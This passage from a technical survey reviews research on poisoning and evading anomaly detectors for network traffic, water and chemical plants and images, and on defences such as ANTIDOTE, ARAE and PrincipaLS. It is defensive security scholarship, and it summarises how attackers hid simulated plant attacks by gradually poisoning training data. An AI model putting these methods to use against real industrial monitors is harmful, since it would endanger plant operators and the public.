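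*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compares attackers with different amounts of information. The first knew nothing about the traffic and added chaff at random times. The second could see the traffic on the link where the flood would enter and added the most chaff when that link was already busy, which increases the variance more than random timing does. The third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The table combines the two papers' results for the second and third attackers.

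| Attacker's view of the traffic | Extra traffic on the poisoned links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0% | 4% |
| Entry link only | 4% | 8% |
| Entry link only | 10% | 24% |
| All links, including the future | 10% | 38% |
| All links, including the future | 30% | about 90% |

No real attacker could know as much as the third one, which the researchers included to find the limits of the method. They warn that adding 30% more traffic would probably reveal the poisoning. The rise in missed floods from 4% to 24% is more realistic because the attacker needs to see only one link, though the detector still caught about three floods in four.

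The third attacker could add chaff anywhere in the network, but an approximate solution to their optimisation problem added it only to the links the flood would use. Their advantage over the second attacker therefore came from better timing rather than wider access.

Spreading the poison over several weeks reduced the amount needed. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call the Boiling Frog attack, the attacker adds a little more chaff each week, and the operator retrains the detector on the traffic it did not flag. When traffic grew 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of evading detection.

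The 2009 paper tested the gradual attack on artificial traffic without long-term drift, because the real traffic changed too much for PCA to work consistently from one week to the next. The paper argues that the artificial data should have been easy for PCA, so its failure there is strong evidence against PCA. But on a real network, natural drift might undo some of the poisoning before the attacker could exploit it.

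Keeping more than four directions did not help. A larger subspace can reconstruct more normal traffic, but it is also more likely to include the direction the attacker has made prominent.

### ANTIDOTE and robust statistics

PCA finds the directions in which the data has the largest standard deviation, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE, the defence in the 2009 paper, instead maximises the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the points from their median. Multiplying this by 1.486 makes it match the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

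The readings −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a standard deviation of 1.58 and a scaled median absolute deviation of 1.49. If an attacker changes the 2 to 100, the standard deviation rises to about 45, but the scaled median absolute deviation stays at 1.49. An attacker has to control about half of the data to make the median absolute deviation arbitrarily large.

The directions that maximise this measure have no simple formula, so ANTIDOTE searches for them with an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID. The algorithm compares candidate directions over a grid of angles, keeps the best and searches again on a finer grid. It then removes the variation along the chosen direction from the data and looks for the next one. ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a kind of median instead of the mean.

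ANTIDOTE also changes how the threshold is set. The original detector's formula assumes normally distributed residuals, but Rubinstein and colleagues found many more large residuals than that assumption predicts. With the robust directions, the old formula set the threshold far too low, which would have caused many false alarms. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and estimates its centre and width from medians so that poisoned data has little effect on them.

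In one illustration with 35% poisoning, PCA's main direction swung far towards the attacker's target, while the robust direction moved much less. Rubinstein and colleagues report that, after poisoning, ANTIDOTE detected more floods than PCA, rejected more of the poisoned training data, and protected nearly all routes through the network. On clean data, it missed floods and raised false alarms at about the same rates as PCA. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), a later book chapter on the same experiments, adds that the poisoned robust detector had a significantly lower false-alarm rate.

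The defence therefore had little downside on this network, but it can be slow to adapt to a real change in traffic. If a new service creates an unusual traffic pattern for 30% of the week, a method that resists 30% contamination may ignore that pattern. The operator would then get false alarms until the new pattern became common enough to affect the medians.

### Poisoning an autoencoder

With the running mean, the attacker can calculate the effect of each point in advance. An autoencoder has no such formula, because the poison affects the detector only through the weights that training happens to produce. Kravchik and colleagues therefore write the attack as one optimisation inside another. Slightly simplified, the attacker looks for a set of poisoned readings P that will

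minimise L(a, w*), where w* minimises the training loss on D and P together, subject to A(P, w*) ≤ τ and A(V, w*) ≤ τ

Here, a is the planned attack, L is its reconstruction loss, D is the clean training data, and w* is the weights after retraining. The two conditions require that neither the poison nor V, a set of clean readings, raises an alarm at the threshold τ. The second condition matters because careless poisoning can distort the model so badly that it flags normal operation.

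The score A is the largest absolute error among the sensors at each moment, rather than the mean squared error used so far. The detector raises an alarm only if A stays above the threshold for a set number of moments in a row.

Kravchik and colleagues tested two ways of generating poisoned training data. In interpolation, the attacker creates readings part of the way between normal readings and the planned attack, checks that the detector accepts them, retrains it on them and repeats. If the detector raises an alarm, the attacker tries a smaller step. The back-gradient method works backwards through the training steps to estimate how changing the poisoned data would alter the detector's final weights. It takes more computation but can find less obvious ways to poison the detector.

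The attacker in these experiments falsifies one sensor and has white-box access, including knowledge of when the operator retrains. However, the plant's controller receives the same false readings as the detector, so a false water level also changes what the pumps do, and the poisoning itself can disturb the plant. In Erba and colleagues' concealment experiments, the attacker could send the detector a separate set of false readings that differed greatly from the plant's actual behaviour.

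### Two opposite results from the same water plant

Both early studies used SWaT, a dataset from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. It contains 51 sensor and equipment readings for each second of seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. In a typical attack, a false sensor reading makes a tank appear nearly empty, so the plant keeps filling it until it overflows.

Kravchik and Shabtai concluded in *Can't Boil This Frog* (February 2020) that autoencoders were resilient to poisoning. They tried to hide ten of the SWaT attacks and failed with all of them at full size. When they made the false readings smaller, they could hide four, though one of these was small enough to pass without any poison. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three, and lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 stopped the fourth.

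In December 2020, the same two researchers and Battista Biggio posted the paper with the two-level formulation, in which they reached the opposite conclusion. Interpolation now hid all seven attacks they tried when the detector reconstructed sequences of two readings, and six of the seven when it reconstructed sequences of 30.

| | February 2020 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, from the recordings | Seven of the same ten, recreated in normal data |
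| Size of the false readings | Up to about 22 times the normal range | At most the width of the normal range |
| Readings in the model | Two, or four in some tests | Three or four |
| Length of the input sequences | 2 | 2 to 30 |
| Threshold, as a share of the normal range | 0.2 or 0.1 | 0.2 or 0.1 |
| Attacks hidden | None at full size | Seven at length 2, six at length 30 |

The difference comes partly from the size of the attacks. In the February study, the false readings often went far beyond anything in the training data. One water level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal value was 1. The December study left out the three attacks that did not involve water levels, including the most extreme ones, and recreated the others at a more moderate size. Its tests on artificial signals also showed that readings outside the normal range are harder to hide. Poisoning could hide a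 change of up to 0.9 where the false signal started from the lowest point of a wave, but at most 0.5 where it started from the highest, which was also the most that the network's output layer allowed.

Size cannot explain everything, though, because two attacks, numbered 33 and 36 in the dataset, used the same four readings in both studies. In the February study, poisoning could not hide either attack, even after the researchers cut the false readings to a quarter of the normal range. In the December study, one or two poisoned samples were enough to hide them at sequence length 2. The extra sensors therefore did not provide the protection that the February paper attributed to them.

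How the researchers created the attacks may well matter more. The SWaT recordings contain the falsified readings but not the true ones, so in February the attacker had no genuine readings to start from. By December, Kravchik and colleagues had decided that reconstructing the true values was too imprecise and would distort the experiment, so they applied the same falsifications to stretches of normal operation, where they knew the true values.

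This gave the attacker a realistic starting point, but it also made the target easier, because the recreated attacks changed only the falsified sensor and left everything else as normal. In the recordings, the plant reacted to the false reading, so other sensors changed too. The researchers also trained the December detector to a lower error. The later paper does not cite the earlier one or test these changes separately, so readers cannot tell how much each contributed.

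The December result is still enough to reject the general claim that such detectors resist poisoning, but it doesn't show that poisoning is quick. Each poisoned sample is a series of readings long enough to cover at least one cycle of the plant's normal behaviour. At sequence length 30, interpolation needed 5 to 39 of these samples for the attacks it succeeded in hiding. On the artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poisoned data as original training data.

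### Poisoning a plant that reacts

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) addressed the missing reactions by using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers have long used to test control systems. The plant has 41 measurements and 12 variables that its controllers can adjust, and it shuts down if a pressure, level or temperature leaves the safe range.

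In each of four attacks, false readings from one sensor eventually caused the plant to shut down. The attacks were designed to put time and distance between the false readings and their effects. In one attack, the false readings had already stopped when the plant shut down, and the fault appeared in a different vessel.

Poisoning the detector's training data in such a plant is much harder than adding samples to a file. The controllers responded to each poisoned reading, which changed other readings and could raise an alarm. The same false reading could cause a shutdown at one moment and not at another. Earlier poisoned readings also made a shutdown more likely, so the attacker risked stopping the plant before the detector had learned to miss the attack.

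Kravchik and colleagues solved this with two more models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict shutdowns. They needed simulated attacks to train both models, and the data for the shutdown model ranged from 518 cases for one attack to 19,537 for another. They dropped the back-gradient method here because its results were too unpredictable, and used interpolation instead, which succeeded for all four attacks.

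| Attack | Poisoned samples | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alerts came just before the shutdown, too late to be much use. The detector reconstructed four or fewer signals in each case, so one that covered the whole plant might have detected side effects elsewhere. The attacker also had a perfect copy of the plant to practise on. A state-sponsored group might build a good simulator of its target, but the simulator would have to be accurate enough to predict the effects of poisoning on a real plant.

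The study also used artificial signals to test what happens when the attacker is wrong about the detector. Poison worked on the attacker's own model in 16 settings. It also worked in 13 of those settings when the detector was trained with one alternative method, and in 9 when it was trained with another. (The paper gives lower percentages, 40% and 28%, because it counts each setting twice.) Poison designed for short input sequences usually worked on detectors with longer ones, but the reverse was rarely true.

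Poison designed for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 settings, although it lowered that network's reconstruction error on the attack by a similar amount. Evasion at test time transferred between architectures much more easily in Erba and colleagues' experiments. One plausible reason is that evasion only requires both models to classify the same data as normal, whereas poisoning also requires training to change them in the same way. Using a different architecture is therefore a useful obstacle, but an attacker with more time might overcome it, because the poison did lower the error.

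### Contamination without an optimising attacker

Anomalies can also enter the training data without such careful planning. A fault may go unnoticed for a week, or an intruder may already be active when the operator records supposedly normal traffic. *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Vlajic, 2018) studies a simple deliberate attack, in which the attacker gradually adds existing malicious samples to the training set. The attacker needs neither the detector's weights nor a copy of the plant.

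A small share of anomalies in the training data can have a large effect because the training loss is an average of squared errors. Suppose 1% of the training examples are anomalies with a squared error of 1.00 each, and the other 99% have a squared error of 0.01. The anomalies then contribute 0.0100 to the average and the normal examples 0.0099. If the network has enough capacity for both, training can reduce the loss about as much by learning to reconstruct the anomalies as by reconstructing the normal examples perfectly.

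Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl described this effect in image detectors in 2019. The network learned the common images first, but as training continued, its error on the outliers fell too, and detection got worse. Stopping early would help, but the operator can't reliably tell when to stop without labelled anomalies.

If the network still reconstructs the anomalies badly, they raise the threshold instead. When 20% of the training examples are anomalies and have the highest errors, only a quarter of them exceed a threshold set at the 95th percentile, so the detector will miss about three quarters of similar anomalies.

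Accidental anomalies in the training data are often extreme, so a median or an early version of the detector can identify them. Deliberate poison is harder to identify because a careful attacker chooses samples that the current detector accepts.

### What the defences cost

Lowering the threshold makes poisoning harder because each poisoned point must stay closer to what the detector already accepts. With the running mean of 1,000 points, moving the mean by two units takes 1,718 poisoned points if the radius is 2, but 6,389 if it is 1. Kravchik and colleagues saw the same tendency in autoencoders. As they lowered the threshold for one SWaT attack, the attacker needed more and more samples, until no poison worked. They could lower the threshold on SWaT from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms, but few operators can expect that much room, since SWaT's normal data cover only a week at one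 small plant. Where the threshold is already tight, lowering it further causes more false alarms.

Longer input sequences force the attacker to fit the plant's behaviour over more time. Moving from single readings to sequences of 10 to 40 lowered the detector's F1 score (which combines recall with the share of alarms that are genuine) on SWaT from 0.846 to between 0.824 and 0.831. This drop is small, but the benefit was uneven. At sequence length 30, interpolation still hid six of the seven attacks, although it usually needed more samples.

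In a test on artificial signals, a pair of detectors with different sequence lengths was harder to poison than either detector alone. The pair raised an alarm if either detector did. The table gives the number of poisoned samples that the interpolation attack needed.

| Detector | Attack of size 0.4 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Sequence length 22 | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

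However, using two detectors can increase false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of normal moments, the pair will flag between 1% and 2%. Combining an autoencoder with a convolutional network might work even better, because the poison transferred poorly between them, but the study did not test that pair against an attacker targeting both.

Rejecting suspicious training samples is standard practice, but in a gradual attack the attacker can keep each step small enough to pass. Beggel and colleagues used a stricter test based on both the reconstruction error and the latent code, and removed images whose codes were improbable. Any such rule can also keep legitimate changes out of the training data. If a plant installs a new pump and the detector flags its readings, the detector never trains on them, and the false alarms continue until someone intervenes.

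Robust autoencoders are meant to limit the effect of outliers in the training data on a neural network, as ANTIDOTE does for PCA. Zhou and Paffenroth's 2017 design splits the training data X into a part L that the autoencoder should reconstruct and a part S that it may ignore. Training keeps the reconstruction error on L low and adds a penalty, weighted by λ, for everything placed in S. If λ is small, more poison can be moved into S, but so will rare normal behaviour, which the detector will later flag. If λ is large, S stays nearly empty and the network behaves like an ordinary autoencoder. The method suits isolated outliers better than gradual poisoning, because poison that the network can already reconstruct fairly well is unlikely to end up in S.

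Trusted reference data set a firmer limit. Suppose an operator always trains the mean detector on 90% old, verified data and 10% new data. Even if every new point is poisoned, the mean can move by only 0.1/0.9, or a ninth of a radius, the same limit as for an attacker who supplies a tenth of the stream. But if the process itself moves by one radius, the detector's mean moves by only a tenth of that distance. Someone then has to verify new reference data manually, which automatic retraining was supposed to avoid.

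An operator can also use trusted data to test each new version of the detector before switching to it. The test set should include known attacks as well as clean normal data, because Kravchik and colleagues' attacker already requires the poisoned detector to raise no alarm on the latter. Reconstruction errors on the known attacks should stay high after every retraining, and a sudden or steady fall would be a reason to keep the old version. The test might still miss poison aimed at an attack unlike any in the set. A few errors will also fall for innocent reasons, so people would have to investigate some harmless updates.

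## Which changes to the detector make evasion harder?

Designers try to make evasion harder by changing what the detector can reconstruct, how they train it or how it scores an input, whereas defences against poisoning control what enters the training data. On handwritten digits, one change to the detector raised the AUROC under a strong attack from 0.051 to 0.706. But most of that gain came from preventing false alarms. When the attacker only tried to hide anomalies, as an intruder would, the undefended detector did better than the defended one.

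### Limiting what the detector can reconstruct

One way to stop an autoencoder from reconstructing anomalies is to build every reconstruction from stored examples of normal data. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, put a memory of N typical normal codes, m₁ to m_N, between the encoder and the decoder. Training adjusts these codes along with the rest of the network. For a new input with code z, the detector then works as follows:

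1. It measures how similar z is to each stored code, using the cosine of the angle between them.
2. It turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It sets small weights to zero and rescales the others.
4. It gives the decoder the weighted average w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N instead of z.

In the plant with two pumps that never run together, suppose the code consists of the two flows, the memory holds one code for each pump running at 10 litres a second, and the detector drops weights below 0.3.

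| Pump A, pump B, drain | Situation | Reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | Pump A running normally | 10, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 100, 0, 0 | Impossible flow | 10, 0, 0 | 2,700 |
| 10, 10, 0 | Both pumps at full flow | 5, 5, 0 | 16.7 |
| 5, 5, 0 | Both pumps at half flow | 5, 5, 0 | 0 |
| 5, 0, 0 | Pump A at half flow | 10, 0, 0 | 8.3 |

The memory catches the impossible flow, which a linear autoencoder would reconstruct perfectly. It doesn't catch both pumps running at half flow, because the average of two normal codes can be the code of an anomaly. Dropping small weights doesn't help, since each pump's code has a weight of one half, which is too large to be dropped.

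The last row is a false alarm, caused by a memory that holds too little of the plant's normal variety. Gong and colleagues used 100 stored codes for handwritten digits and 500 for small colour photographs, and found that the exact number mattered little as long as it was large enough. Bouman and Heskes, however, write that a memory severely reduces the network's ability to reconstruct and makes it considerably harder to train.

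Other designers leave the reconstruction alone and add a second score for how unusual the code is. Bouman and Heskes describe two examples from 2018. Zong and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the codes, expecting anomalies to have improbable ones. Denouden and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance,

√((z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ))

where μ is the mean of the normal codes and Σ their covariance matrix. This measures how many standard deviations a code lies from the mean, allowing for correlations. If the flow meters' codes average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the reading of 50 litres a second is 90 standard deviations away, so the detector catches it despite its perfect reconstruction.

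Distance from a single mean works badly as an anomaly score when the normal data form several groups. Suppose the code is near 10 when pump A runs and near −10 when pump B runs, and each runs half the time. The mean is then 0 and the standard deviation about 10, so normal codes are about one standard deviation from the mean. A code of 0, which no normal reading produces, has a distance of zero and therefore gets a more normal score than any of them. A mixture with one Gaussian for each pump would avoid this mistake.

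Bouman and Heskes object that anomalies can also have codes close to those of normal data, so neither distance nor density is reliable. In their digit experiments, the low-error image from the detector trained on 4s, 5s and 7s had a code well outside the normal ones, so a density score would probably have caught it. But the mixture of a 0 and a 1 had a code on the border between the two classes, where a density score could easily accept it. They based their objection on maps of the latent space, though, and didn't test either of the 2018 detectors.

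### Penalising anomalies that the network reconstructs well

A designer can search during training for anomalous inputs that have low reconstruction error and raise that error, instead of adding a second score. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) started from an autoencoder that was trained on handwritten digits but also reconstructed plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits. It failed to reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it was not simply copying its input.

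Their normalised autoencoder treats the reconstruction error A(x) as a statement about probability:

p(x) = exp(−A(x)/T) / Ω

T is a constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−A(x)/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. An anomaly with a low error now takes probability away from the normal data. Making the training data as probable as possible means minimising

(average of A(x) over the training data) + T · log Ω

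The first term on its own would train an ordinary autoencoder. The second grows when the network also reconstructs many other inputs well.

With two flow meters that can each read from 0 to 100, the simple detector's error depends only on the gap between the readings. The model therefore spreads its probability almost evenly along the line of equal readings. Normal flow, between 4 and 6, gets only about 2% of it, so about 98% of inputs drawn at random from the model would be anomalies. The training objective would favour higher errors on these anomalies. A linear autoencoder could not achieve this, but a non-linear network can.

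Nobody can calculate Ω directly for images, so training draws samples from the model instead. Each sample starts at some point and moves towards lower reconstruction error in repeated steps, with some random noise. Each training update then lowers the error of the normal data and raises the error of the samples.

The starting point of the samples affects which low-error regions the search can find. Starting from the training data is quick, but a short search may never reach a low-error region far away. Yoon and colleagues start from outputs of the decoder, which usually have small errors. Bouman and Heskes recommend a similar search for finding a detector's weak spots, but here training also corrects the weak spots found.

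Yoon and colleagues report a significant improvement in detecting outliers, but this is a weaker result than resistance to an attacker, who needs only one low-error region within reach of the planned anomaly. Sampling enough to find every such region at each training step would take far too much computation, so some may remain. Even the shorter searches considerably increase the computation needed for training.

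### Training on perturbed normal data

Erba and colleagues ruled out adversarial training for detectors trained only on normal data. Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) likewise argued in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* that many existing defences don't suit unsupervised detectors. A designer who has no anomalies to perturb can still perturb normal data.

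Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, did this with images. For each normal image x, their method finds an altered image x* within the perturbation budget whose code is as far as possible from the code of x. With g as the encoder and h as the decoder, it then trains the network to minimise

‖x − h(g(x*))‖² + γ · ‖g(x*) − g(x)‖²

The first term trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one, and the second keeps the two codes close. The weight γ was 0.1.

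Salehi and colleagues designed ARAE mainly to improve detection of ordinary anomalies. With each of the ten digits in turn as the normal class, its average AUROC was 0.975, compared with 0.959 for an autoencoder trained with random noise. After training on 8s, the noise-trained network reproduced a 1 perfectly, while ARAE turned it into an 8. Salehi and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it to lower each network's reconstruction error. The resulting images looked much more like 8s with ARAE than with the noise-trained network.

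ARAE was tested once against an attack, which altered normal 8s to raise their reconstruction error and left the other digits alone. ARAE's AUROC was 0.86 with an attack budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and 0.76 with a budget of 0.1. A competing detector scored 0.56 and 0.17 at the same budgets. On unaltered images of this digit, that detector had been slightly better than ARAE, at 0.953 against 0.924.

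Lo, Oza and Patel later tested ARAE in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021), using a stronger attack that altered both normal images and anomalies. With an attack budget of about 0.1, ARAE's average AUROC over the ten digits was 0.133. They rebuilt ARAE on a different network, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the low score makes it hard to call ARAE robust.

One likely reason is that ARAE trains against an attack on the code rather than on the reconstruction error. Salehi and colleagues argue that attacking the code is stronger, because the decoder may undo a change in the code. But when Lo and colleagues compared the two on an undefended digit detector, the attack on the error was stronger, reducing AUROC to 0.051, against 0.773 for the attack on the code. In the ARAE experiments, training against the code attack improved detection of anomalies without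 an attack, 0.975 against 0.964, but this doesn't show that it makes evasion harder. Bouman and Heskes also doubt that ARAE makes a detector reliable, again because anomalies can have codes close to normal ones.

A detector can be trained on random changes to its data, which take less computation to produce than the carefully chosen changes an attacker would make. In papers from 2021 and 2024, Astrid and colleagues added noise to normal data to make artificial anomalies, then trained the network to reconstruct the original data. According to Bouman and Heskes, the results look promising, but the papers do not establish how much of the improvement comes from the network reconstructing fewer anomalies that lie far from the normal data.

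Flatscher and colleagues trained their water-network detector with the same loss as ARAE and then tried to hide anomalies from it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that failed and the average size of the change needed to evade detection, divided by the number of features the attacker could alter.

| Features the attacker can alter | Failed, ordinary training | Failed, adversarial training | Change needed, ordinary | Change needed, adversarial |
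|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 0.0123 | 0.0215 |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 0.0114 | 0.0082 |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 0.0069 | 0.0107 |
| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 0.0018 | 0.0210 |

When the attacker could alter all 51 features, adversarial training nearly doubled the average change needed to evade the detector, but more attacks succeeded. This can happen if the average covers only successful attacks, as its definition implies. Suppose seven of ten attacks succeed against the first detector, each with a change of 1. Against the second detector, those seven succeed with the same changes, and so does an eighth with a change of 9. The average rises from 1 to 2 even though the second detector is worse. The share of attacks that fail is therefore the better guide, and it rose only when the attacker could alter 13 features.

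Flatscher and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation. It adds random noise to the inputs and penalises changes in the code, and its results were mixed too. Neither method had much effect on ordinary detection, with F1 scores of 0.668 for the original detector, 0.678 after adversarial training and 0.656 with random noise.

### Removing the attacker's changes from the code

Lo and colleagues combined adversarial training with a method called PrincipaLS, which simplifies the code before it reaches the decoder. In a convolutional autoencoder, the code is a small grid with a list of numbers at each position. The grid in their tests was 4 by 4. PrincipaLS applies PCA to it twice:

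- At each position, it replaces the list with a single number, which measures how far the list lies along one learned direction. This leaves 16 numbers.
- It then describes those 16 numbers as a combination of eight learned patterns, which leaves eight.

PrincipaLS then reverses both steps to give the decoder a code of the original size. It learns the direction and patterns from normal data during training and keeps them fixed afterwards, so an attacker can influence the reconstruction only through those eight numbers. For example, suppose the list at one position has two numbers and the learned direction is (1, 0). If an attacker shifts the list by (0.1, 3), PrincipaLS keeps the 0.1 and discards the 3.

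An attacker who knows this can aim along the learned direction instead. But the decoder will still receive a combination of normal patterns, so it should reconstruct an anomaly as something close to normal data. In one set of examples, a detector trained on 2s reconstructed every attacked digit as a 2.

To test the method, Lo and colleagues altered every test image in the direction that hurts the detector most. The attack maximises

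y · ‖x̂ − x‖

where x is the altered image, x̂ is its reconstruction, and y is 1 for a normal image and −1 for an anomaly. It therefore raises the error of normal images and lowers that of anomalies. This is a harsh test, since few real attackers control both kinds of input. For the first three datasets, each class served in turn as the normal one, and the table gives average AUROCs.

| Images | Budget | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Adversarial training, attacked | PrincipaLS, clean | PrincipaLS, attacked |
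|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25/255 | 0.964 | 0.051 | 0.357 | 0.973 | 0.706 |
| Clothing | 16/255 | 0.892 | 0.088 | 0.368 | 0.909 | 0.613 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 0.550 | 0.034 | 0.145 | 0.577 | 0.246 |
| Industrial products (MVTec-AD) | 2/255 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.638 | 0.243 |
| Surveillance video | 8/255 | 0.523 | 0.034 | 0.168 | 0.498 | 0.223 |

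PrincipaLS improved every score under attack and slightly improved the clean scores on the first three datasets. On the last three, the attacked detector still did worse than guessing. Detection on those three was weak even for clean images, perhaps partly because the tests shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which would erase many small defects.

Both rounds of PCA made evasion harder. On digits, adversarial training alone gave an AUROC of 0.357 under attack, which rose to 0.566 with the first round and 0.706 with both. Keeping 64 directions at each position, rather than one, lowered the AUROC under attack to 0.557 but barely changed it on clean images. Using only one pattern in the second round lowered the AUROC to 0.549 under attack and 0.937 on clean images, because it lost too much of the normal data.

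PrincipaLS discards so much information that it works only if the normal data are simple. When Lo and colleagues added it to a ten-class image classifier, accuracy on clean photographs fell from 94.0% to 36.0%. With PrincipaLS, a detector that treated two digits, 0 and 2, as normal scored 0.954 on clean images but only 0.412 under attack. That was much better than the 0.051 it scored under attack without a defence, but it suggests that PrincipaLS would protect a plant with many operating modes less well than the single-digit results imply.

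Lo and colleagues also gave the attacker an extra objective aimed at PrincipaLS. In one version, the attacker tried to keep the PCA steps from changing the code, which would cancel the defence. In another, it tried to push the simplified code as far as possible from its original value. Neither made the attack stronger, probably because the main objective already accounted for PrincipaLS.

### Is adversarial training possible without anomalies?

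The PrincipaLS results show that a designer can train a detector against attacks without having any anomalies. Whether this helps depends on what the attacker wants. Lo and colleagues also tested the two halves of their attack separately, with these AUROCs:

| Images | Attacker's aim | No defence | Adversarial training | PrincipaLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Make normal images look anomalous | 0.167 | 0.745 | 0.905 |
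| | Hide anomalies | 0.939 | 0.753 | 0.881 |
| Clothing | Make normal images look anomalous | 0.284 | 0.656 | 0.786 |
| | Hide anomalies | 0.788 | 0.677 | 0.781 |
| Colour photographs | Make normal images look anomalous | 0.111 | 0.309 | 0.399 |
| | Hide anomalies | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.407 |

Adversarial training and PrincipaLS were both very effective at preventing false alarms. Against an attacker hiding anomalies, adversarial training made the detector worse on digits and clothing. PrincipaLS did slightly worse than no defence on those two, but better than no defence on photographs. Lo and colleagues attribute the worse results to overfitting, since the training included perturbed normal images but no perturbed anomalies.

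Erba and colleagues were therefore wrong if they meant that nobody can train such a detector adversarially, but their doubt that this would help against intruders has some support. In the water-network experiment, adversarial training let more anomalies through in most cases. It makes more sense where an attacker might flood the operator with false alarms or discredit genuine photographs, as with the image detectors discussed earlier.

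The undefended digit detector has an AUROC of 0.939, but it still isn't safe from an attacker who can choose an anomaly that is easy to hide.

### Searching for a better reconstruction

An encoder can react sharply to a small change in its input, and an attacker can exploit this to change the reconstruction error. Goodge and colleagues try to prevent it by improving the reconstruction before scoring it. Their Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE) starts from the encoder's code z and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the difference between the input and the decoder's output:

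z ← z − α · (gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to z)

Here α is the step size. The final code should give a reconstruction close to the possible decoder output nearest the input, whatever starting code the encoder gives.

If the search always found the nearest point, there would be a firm limit on what an attacker could gain. Let D(x) be the distance from an input x to the surface, and suppose the attacker changes x to y, a distance of at most ε. If f(y) is the point on the surface nearest to y, then

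D(x) ≤ ‖x − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − f(y)‖ ≤ ε + D(y)

so the attacker can reduce the distance by at most ε. For the two flow meters, the readings 5 and 8 lie about 2.12 from the line of equal readings. An attacker who can move them by 1 in total can bring them no closer than 1.12. The detector's threshold of 0.04 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28, so it would still raise an alarm.

However, APAE only approximates the nearest point. Gradient descent can stop at a code that is only locally optimal, in which case the limit no longer holds. The limit also doesn't help detect anomalies that are already on the surface, such as the flow meters' reading of 50 litres a second.

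APAE's search can make some anomalies harder to detect. If an anomaly has a high error only because the encoder gave it a poor code, searching for a better code lowers that error.

APAE's second component divides each feature's error by that feature's typical error, so that a few noisy sensors don't dominate the score. This scaling mainly improves detection, since it doesn't by itself limit what an attacker can change.

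Goodge and colleagues designed APAE to protect detectors for industrial sensor data against attackers who hide anomalies. It helped little when Lo and colleagues tested it on images and attacked both normal inputs and anomalies. Average AUROC under attack rose from 0.051 to 0.104 on digits and from 0.088 to 0.174 on clothing, while AUROC without an attack fell from 0.964 to 0.925 on digits and from 0.892 to 0.861 on clothing. Lo and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they did not include APAE in their separate test of attackers who only hide anomalies, the case it was designed for.

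*A Subspace Projection Approach to Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) changes the score without any search, by counting only the error in directions the network normally reconstructs well. This raised a plain autoencoder's AUROC on clean CIFAR-10 images from 0.569 to 0.593. However, an attacker who knew the method could make changes in the directions the score ignores.

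A diffusion model trained to remove noise from normal data could clean an input and reconstruct it at the same time. The detector would add random noise to the input, have the model remove it in one step, and score the input by how much it differs from the result. The noise should drown out a small adversarial change, and the model should replace an anomaly with something more normal. Doing both jobs together avoids a separate cleaning step, which could remove the anomaly along with the attacker's changes and leave the detector with nothing to find.

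Too little noise leaves the attacker's changes in place, while too much also destroys details of normal inputs, which raises their errors. Jiang and colleagues' separate cleaning step showed that losing detail is a real risk, because it removed the small residuals that their detectors relied on.

### Choosing whose data to train on

A designer can also leave the detector's model unchanged and choose its training data more carefully. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) does this for anomaly detectors that check patient readings before they reach a medical prediction model. The detectors protect the prediction model from an attacker who might, for instance, falsify a patient's glucose readings so that it recommends too much insulin.

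ROAST simulates attacks on every patient's records. It scores the impact of each attack by squaring the change in the falsified reading and multiplying the result by a weight for how strongly that reading is associated with the predicted outcome. It then groups patients whose scores follow a similar pattern over time. The detector trains only on the group with the lower impact scores, using both their normal records and simulated attacks on them. Elnawawy and colleagues expect these patients' records to be more regular, so that attacks stand out more.

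ROAST, which trains detectors on a selected group of patients, was tested on data for predicting blood glucose, deaths in hospital and sepsis. Compared with training on every patient's normal records, it raised recall by a relative average of 16.2% against a black-box attack and 3.93% against a simple white-box attack. The gains varied widely. The largest was 89.8%, for a one-class support vector machine on the hospital-death data, while a detector based on a generative adversarial network did not improve against the white-box attack. Average recall also rose for attacks on patients outside the selected group, from 0.65 to 0.71.

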